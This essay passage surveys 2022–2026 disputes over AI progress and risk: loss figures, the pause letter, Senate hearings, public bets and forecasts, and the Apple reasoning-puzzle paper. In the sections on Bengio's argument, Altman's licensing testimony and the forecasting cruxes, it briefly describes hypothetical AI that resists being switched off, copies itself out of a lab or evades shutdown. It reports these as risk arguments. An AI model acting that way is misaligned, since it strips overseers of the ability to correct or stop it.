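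OpenAI supplied better evidence in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict a sample of the company's code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

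Most of that improvement is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi remarks that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Pretraining at OpenAI had stalled. The models still became far more capable in those years, mainly through reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks and an automatic score rewards success.

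Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied on 4 December with figures showing that a model's loss can be a poor guide to its ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports them. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all of them, with a loss of 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

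In 2026 loss began falling quickly again. Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and a colleague at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A scaling law alone would not predict this, because it gives a loss that falls more and more slowly when computing power grows at a steady rate.

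Pachocki attributes the change mostly to research and computing investments that took years to produce results, and only in smaller part to AI doing some of the research. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) complained that METR had left out the dullest explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used all the accumulated research and hardware at once. This explanation fits the dates, and it would make the new rate a poor guide to the years ahead. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement itself.

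Marcus was wrong that deep learning was hitting a wall. It continued to improve through the years when pretraining did not, and the return to bigger and better pretraining brought the strongest models yet. But his point that how well a model predicts words is a poor measure of its other abilities has held up. Pachocki concedes much of it, writing that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky writes that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted this.

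Pachocki now wants labs to agree on a level of loss that none will go below until they can monitor their models better. He expects further dramatic abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but cannot say what they will be. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the disclosure but objects that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. By his figures, a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

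### The pause letter

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 brought these arguments to a much larger public. Four days later Altman responded to the well-known criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots" by writing "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke contains a serious challenge, since anyone who dismisses a machine for recombining its training data should explain what people do differently. Bender answers that people have something they mean to say.

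By March 2023, people were arguing more about whether to stop building the models than about whether they worked. That month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute asked labs and outside experts to write shared safety rules during the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to stop. The signatories included Marcus, Bengio, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

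Marcus's signature looked odd to people who remembered the essay, because there seemed little reason to forbid larger models if they were about to stop improving. He answered that mediocre AI can be dangerous too, since unreliable software that writes fluently can spread falsehoods and bad medical advice to millions of people. He expected companies to deploy it faster than anyone could check it.

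The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support a sentence about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Gebru protested that the paper had warned against believing that AI had such intelligence. In their joint reply, she and her co-authors asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

The critics said the letter's talk of digital minds overshadowed its better recommendations, partly because they worried about lawmakers' limited time. But those recommendations, which included audits, liability and watermarks for synthetic images, would also help with present harms. The two groups wanted many of the same laws but disagreed about why.

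Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little, and called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep-learning team, opposed the pause. They argued in a live broadcast on 7 April that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and no lab paused.

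### Altman and Marcus before the Senate

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written, in a software clone of his own voice.

Thirteen months after his post about mediocre sceptics, Altman asked the government for almost the same thing as Marcus. He proposed a new agency that would grant and revoke licences for models above a certain level of capability. It would test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of a lab, and independent auditors would check the results. Marcus wanted a drug-style review before release, an agency that could recall products afterwards, and money for safety research. Montgomery preferred to regulate risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

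Altman and Marcus both supported licensing, but for different reasons. Altman thought future models might be dangerous because they could do so much, while Marcus was mainly concerned that models already on sale were dangerous because they were unreliable. Their proposals would therefore have covered different products. A mediocre chatbot with a hundred million users might have needed no licence under Altman's plan, but would have been among the first products examined under Marcus's.

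Blumenthal asked the witnesses for their worst nightmare and suggested job losses as one. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus later told the senators that job losses were not Altman's worst fear and that they ought to find out what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

The main objection to licensing was regulatory capture. A rich company can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot, and people who publish a model for anyone to download cannot guarantee to a regulator how others will use it. Altman told the senators that he did not want to burden small companies or open-source projects. Marcus himself warned that badly made rules could keep out small firms and achieve nothing else.

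Altman gave people more reason for suspicion eight days later in London, when he told reporters that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days after that, he said the company had no plans to leave. He objected that the draft might class general-purpose models such as ChatGPT as high-risk, which is a separate issue from whether the most powerful models need a licence. Still, he had been more willing to accept a US licensing law, which nobody had yet written and Congress never passed, than the EU's actual draft.

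### Extinction, and three prize-winners who disagreed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

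The sentence was short so that people with different reasons could agree to it. It mentions no probability, mechanism or policy, which made it easier to sign but also limits what a signature proves. The pause letter had called for the labs to stop work, and none of those three executives had signed it. Critics suspected fear marketing, since the warning also signaled to investors how powerful the product was.

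That explanation does not fit Hinton. He had announced on 1 May that he was leaving Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Some former OpenAI staff could not do the same, because until May 2024 the company had departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements. For most of his career Hinton had assumed that the brain learns better than any computer. He changed his mind partly because thousands of copies of a digital model can study different material and then share what they have learned by combining their connection strengths, which is faster than people explaining things to each other.

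Bengio came to similar fears by considering the goals a machine might have. A machine with a harmless goal may still act to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish its job once it is off. If it is also smarter than the people around it, they may be unable to stop it.

LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought their warnings absurdly premature. He argued that language models learn only from text, cannot plan, and understand the physical world less well than a house cat. He also argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution in a social species, not from intelligence, and that engineers would choose machines' goals and build in limits.

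Bengio's argument requires only that an AI have a goal and enough ability to pursue it, not that it wish to dominate. LeCun's better reply was that he expected people to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by building them, testing them and fixing what broke. The remaining disagreement is about whether the first serious failure of a very capable system will be small enough to learn from. Current models provide only indirect evidence on that question.

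After five years of disputes with Marcus, LeCun was now making a similar case against language models. Marcus agreed with LeCun about the models, and he and Hinton were now both campaigning for strict regulation, though the year before Marcus had accused Hinton of trying to crush rival approaches.

### The Munk Debate

The two camps debated in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a long-running public series. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. She is not related to Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots".

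Tegmark and Bengio argued that a threat does not have to be certain or close to deserve serious work. Mitchell thought the usual disaster stories were incoherent because they describe a machine smart enough to outwit humanity but unable to notice that its makers never wanted the result. The standard answer is that a machine may understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else, because training gave it a different goal. Mitchell also warned that talk of extinction would draw attention and money away from harms that people could already document.

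Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the side that gains votes wins under the rules, although almost two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The net change of three points is a poor measure of how many people changed their minds, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The voters had also bought tickets to a debate about AI and extinction, so they were hardly representative of the public.

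### A bill divides them again

The argument became harsher in October 2023, when LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for rules that would put AI in the hands of a few companies. He said that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. Ng similarly accused large companies of using talk of extinction to win rules against their smaller competitors. Hinton answered that his departure from Google did not fit this theory. All of them could be right, since a company can profit from a fear that its scientists sincerely hold.

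SB 1047, a California bill debated in 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and accept liability for some catastrophes. Hinton, Bengio and Marcus supported the bill, while LeCun and Ng opposed it because they feared it would harm open-source models.

The labs also disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules should come from the federal government rather than individual states. Anthropic asked for changes, received many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were being used for something risky. Montgomery had made a similar argument to the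 senators a year earlier.

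## Bets and joint forecasts as ways to settle the argument, 2022 to 2026

Marcus and Altman could disagree for years about whether deep learning had hit a wall because neither had defined what would count as one. From 2022, some people in these disputes tried to avoid this problem by agreeing on a test and a date and betting money on the result. Others gave probabilities for the same events, or worked with their opponents to identify exactly where they disagreed.

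### A fox wearing lipstick

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, made one of the best-documented bets. In 2022 he asked DALL-E 2 for a stained-glass window of a woman in a library with a raven perched on her shoulder and carrying a key. One result was half human and half raven. The program could draw all the parts but could not arrange them correctly. Researchers call this skill compositionality.

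Alexander expected a few months of research to solve the problem. A reader named Vitor replied that the errors came from the lack of any internal model of the world, and that a real solution would need something close to human-level AI. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he took the bet because he had seen the same cycle several times. A company shows off a new AI, somebody ("usually Gary Marcus") finds a trivial task it fails and concludes that the task needs true intelligence, and then a bigger AI of the same kind does it.

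Alexander and his opponent agreed on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would get ten tries at each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If they disagreed about the result, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

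The bet allowed ten tries per scene, which made it fairly lenient. A program that draws a scene correctly only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). The bet therefore tested whether a program could draw the scene at all, and a user who wants one good picture on request needs a much higher success rate.

Alexander claimed victory three months later in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not generate people, so it had produced the scenes with robots, and he thought three of the five were right. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff check the pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the red basketball was too orange. Alexander withdrew the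 claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

Chen's team tried again in January 2024 with two newer programs, and the better one, DALL-E 3, got two scenes right. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus had put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%, according to *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022). In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong member gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave it three.

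On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five scenes on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander argued that understanding is only pattern-matching at a deeper level, and that people who called AI a stochastic parrot kept predicting that it would never do things it later did.

Marcus replied the next day with *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, in which he accepted that Alexander had won but disputed the implication in Alexander's post that AI had "mastered" compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at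 the end of 2027 and offered Alexander a new bet.

Training on the published prompts cannot fully explain GPT-4o's success. Marcus reported that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not on the list. Alexander printed a more crowded scene that GPT-4o got wrong. They agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed about what "master" meant. The bet settled Vitor's claim that these scenes were out of reach without human-level AI, but not whether drawing them amounts to understanding, because the two sides had never agreed that it did.

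### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made a more ambitious bet himself on 30 December 2024. His opponent was Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately without spoilers.
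2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, without simply gluing existing code together.
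7. Write books, both fiction and non-fiction, of Pulitzer Prize quality.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar quality.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize quality.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage thought an ordinary adult could do the first four tasks and an expert could do the next two, and they considered the last four to be at the limit of what the most gifted people can do. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that slow progress in robotics would not decide the bet.

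If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges accepted by both men will decide, and may take months to do so. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The systems may be somewhat tailored to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

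If p is Brundage's chance of winning, he breaks even when 2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p), which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. Both men also promised to donate their own stakes even if they won, so the bet in effect decides who picks the charity, but the break-even point stays the same.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17% chance. At that probability, he would lose about $16,260 on average. Brundage may have thought a public test of his views was worth the money. Marcus warned readers not to infer his estimate from the bet's odds. At those odds, even a person who thought Brundage had an 80% chance of winning would expect to make money by taking Marcus's side.

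The forecasters mostly doubted that AI would complete enough of the tasks. On related questions, they gave AI a 99% chance of answering questions about novels and a 90% chance of converting proofs before 2030. But Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks to win, so a system that did the first six would still have to do two of the hardest four.

### Where the ten tasks stood in December 2026

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". That is too low, because under the terms a task counts if AI could do it at reasonable cost, even if no one has demonstrated it.

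The novel-reading task was probably the first that AI could pass. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly scoring of other people's forecasts, Jessica Taylor judged that AI could perhaps pass it by the end of 2025. Models can now take in an entire novel at once, and they have accepted hour-long videos since 2024, so the film task is probably within reach too, though the judges still have to decide what would show that a machine knows when to laugh.

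Legal briefs look feasible as well. Courts have fined lawyers since 2023 for filing briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented, but software can check every citation against a legal database before filing. That leaves the judges to decide whether the argument is persuasive. Obituaries are harder, because no database lists every fact of a person's life, and the prose has to be good. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster's newsletter, still described AI agents' writing as poor in August 2026.

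The same forecaster reported striking progress in mathematics. Within a couple of months, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. In November, with a mathematician guiding it, Anthropic's Claude produced its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

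Converting existing proofs into computer-checkable form should be easier than finding new ones. Marcus and Brundage later suggested testing such conversion on twenty papers from different areas, with no failures allowed, limited to proofs that rely on theorems already in computer-checkable libraries. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper correctly would have only about a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰), though it can keep trying until the checker accepts a proof. It may still prove a theorem subtly different from the one in the paper, which the checker cannot detect.

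Whether a forecast about programming comes true can depend on a single word, such as "reliably." *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the software jobs that would take a person years or decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It expects AI to reach 90% reliability only on such jobs that would take a person hours or days. Writing ten thousand lines of code is therefore well within AI's range, but writing them "reliably" and "bug-free" may not be.

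AI has not yet mastered new games. The task requires learning almost any game in hours at most. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after several months and about 112,000 steps, and a newer Claude model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Both games are decades old, and there are many guides to them online. In the recent card game *Slay the Spire 2*, AI agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models also struggled to improve at a complex board game through repeated play.

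Judging the books and screenplays is a matter of taste, since nobody can measure Pulitzer quality, and a judge who knows that a machine wrote a novel may read it differently. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence found in August that AI could probably make a visual novel (a story game with choices) as good as the worst ones on sale, but not one better than a well-regarded example. The Nobel task depends on definitions, since the prizes do not cover mathematics and the judges would have to decide how much human guidance counts as "little".

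By this reckoning AI could probably do four of the tasks in December 2026: films, novels, briefs and proofs. Obituaries and programming are debatable. Even if the judges accepted both, Brundage would need the video games and one of the three prize-level tasks within thirteen months. Marcus is more likely to win, although the number of tasks AI can do has risen much faster than his "approximately zero" suggests.

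### Bets nobody accepted

Marcus also offered Elon Musk $1 million bets against two of his predictions, and Musk answered neither offer. In April 2024, Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* notes that this claim covers whole professions such as law and accounting.

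Marcus sees Musk's failure to answer the offer as part of a pattern in which Musk postpones his predicted dates and his predictions raise the price of his shares. Musk did postpone the dates, but an unanswered offer is poor evidence that he disbelieves his own forecast, because a million dollars means little to him and accepting would have given a critic publicity. The postponements are also poor evidence, because people who sincerely overrate a technology also keep predicting dates that are too early.

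Another refusal is known only from Marcus's account. He told the news agency AFP that in 2023 LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman offered to bet him any amount that AI would stop inventing facts within three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* reports this without a reply from Hoffman. The prediction was wrong, since models still invent facts.

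In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer challenged Alexander to a three-year wager on AI's effects. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he argued that betting was the only way left to get anyone to take scepticism seriously. He also thinks people should judge AI by what it does now and ignore predictions, which seems inconsistent with betting on the next three years. Still, a wager lets someone with no access to a lab's unreleased models hold confident insiders to their predictions.

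### Predictions and what came of them

Most forecasts in these disputes carried no stake, but some included a date. Taylor collected and scored many of these, and others come from a forecasting tournament that began in 2022.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did, in July 2025 |
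| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025 | "Mostly false", according to Taylor |
| Aidan McLau of OpenAI, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | It did not |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | False in the sense that matters, according to Taylor |
| Miles Brundage, 2025 | AI able to cause an incident with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage that year | Likely false, according to Taylor |
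| Gary Marcus, New Year 2025 | No single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct |
| Gary Marcus, New Year 2025 | Valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025 | OpenAI's rose from just over $150 billion to $300 billion by May |

McLau's forecast concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. One miss does not show that his 60% was a bad estimate, because events with a 60% probability still fail to happen four times in ten. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. McLau scored 0.36, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%, but the measure only becomes informative over many forecasts. AI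 solved a Millennium problem less than a year after his deadline.

Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who expect big changes are more likely to make predictions that others notice. In 2023 she herself had expected AI to keep failing at a type of word puzzle that people find easy, and she later wrote that she had underestimated progress.

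Sceptics' predictions have been most accurate about how useful AI would be in ordinary work. Marcus predicted that AI agents would be far from reliable in 2025. That year Salesforce's chief executive announced an imminent "digital labor revolution", but Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* recounts how ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Sceptics have been least accurate about mathematics, where by August 2026 even the optimistic forecaster at Planned Obsolescence found that progress was well ahead of her forecasts.

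In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The predictions, listed in his *Review of past predictions*, are less daring than that score suggests. In nine of them, he predicted that something "will continue", such as copyright lawsuits, modest profits or AI making things up. He admitted in the same review that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, who had kept giving OpenAI money.

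The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

The researchers had also hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose fears about the distant future to trust, but accurate forecasters were about as likely as inaccurate ones to expect a catastrophe by 2100.

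### Eight weeks among opponents

The institute had already run an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work on a question together, in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI or risk specialists. The eleven participants worried about AI were all specialists, referred by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community, which takes extinction risk especially seriously.

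Sceptics and worried participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity could not recover for at least a million years. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

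The median estimate of AI risk fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that much of this small change had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

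Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The researchers therefore looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change people's minds. A good crux is one where the two possible answers lead to very different estimates of the risk. For example, suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 25% for anyone who is consistent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7).

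One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report that an AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried). The sceptics put the chance of some terrible outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They mostly disagreed about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

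The two sides gave different dates because they reasoned differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. No event in 2030 could prove either starting point wrong, which may be why participants changed their minds so little in eight weeks. The study had eleven people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how experts in general would respond.

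### The agreement between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

A later attempt focused on the next few years and found much more agreement. In April 2025, the month of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. That July, Kapoor and Larsen spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, then drafted a joint statement, and the five others revised it until they could all sign.

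Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published on 12 November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement. The signatories expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet and to behave like other technologies until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology at all if it arrived in the next decade. They also expect AI to beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, but think it may still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

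They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and no AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They think alignment is unsolved and that rapid, secret AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous.

They still disagree about how strong AGI could arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world, which would slow its development, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The *AI 2027* team think automated research could produce it quickly. But when they signed the statement, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than the year in their scenario's title. By February 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

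Opponents could agree on a forecast and still be wrong. The statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently, but within a year of its publication, AI agents were proving open mathematical conjectures. One can object that mathematics is not an experimental science, but neither side had expected anything like the results of 2026 so soon.

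The signatories disagree most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless and until" that happens, and that even then no single milestone in a lab would put everyone out of work.

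## June 2025: the Apple paper on reasoning models and the replies to it

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by six researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models, then the newest kind of language model, on old logic puzzles. In early June 2025, many critics of the labs thought this one set of experiments had settled part of the argument.

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Labs make one by training an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which strengthens the kinds of working that led to correct answers. These models learn to try several approaches and to go back when one fails. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Because pretraining had stalled, much of the industry's hope for further progress rested on these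 models.

### Four puzzles of rising size

Labs usually demonstrated reasoning models on competition mathematics. Shojaee and colleagues distrusted the scores because the questions may have been in the training data. They noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. So they used four puzzles instead, which they could enlarge step by step without changing the rules.

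- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
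- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order and can move only the top block of a stack.

The team ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and compared R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, with V3, the non-reasoning model it was built on. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and a limit of 64,000 tokens, and had to list every move without running any code. A program replayed the list, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong, though the solution did not have to be the shortest.

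On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium sizes, and both kinds fell to almost zero on larger ones. Claude with reasoning solved nearly every five-disk tower and almost no eight-disk tower. Accuracy collapsed at four checkers of each colour (24 moves) in the checkers puzzle and at three actor-agent pairs (11 moves) in the river-crossing puzzle. Beyond these sizes the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

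Shojaee and colleagues then put a method for solving the puzzle into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. This result is striking for Hanoi, because the method produces the solution directly. It is much less significant for Checker Jumping, where the method was to try every legal move and back up at dead ends, so a model that followed it faithfully still had to do the whole search.

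### How Marcus read the results

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". He took it as evidence of the failure outside the training distribution that he had been describing since 1998. He also credited Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who had found similar trouble in o1 and had argued that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match what it does. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957. Marcus concluded that models like Claude or o3 had only a remote chance of reaching AGI.

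Marcus himself pointed out a weakness in the argument, which is that many people also fail at eight disks, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. He answered that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes, and that an AGI should combine human adaptability with that reliability. This is a reasonable demand to make of a product, but it does not address whether such mistakes show an absence of reasoning. Mirzadeh gave a better answer in a message to Marcus, saying that his team was not holding models to a standard that humans fail, and that the evidence was the process the models followed, which was "not logical and intelligent".

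Marcus's essay drew more than 150,000 readers, a record for his newsletter, and *The Guardian* ran an adaptation. Others went much further. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, a post on X announcing that Apple had "proved" that these models don't reason at all got 12 million views. Mowshowitz thought the research was fine but objected to how people were presenting it. Shojaee and colleagues had written that their puzzles represent "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", though their title encouraged the broader reading.

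Several people dismissed the paper because Shojaee had been an intern at Apple. Marcus rightly objected that this had no bearing on whether the lists of moves were correct, and that she had led the work jointly with Mirzadeh, who has a doctorate.

### Whether the answers were too long

The most popular technical objection was that the models had hit their limit of 64,000 tokens. A move in the required format, such as [3, 0, 2] for "disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2", takes about ten tokens, so a complete list for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

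| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for one list | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Nearly always right |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Right less than 80% of the time |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Almost never right |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Almost never right; first error around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost never right; first error before move 50 |
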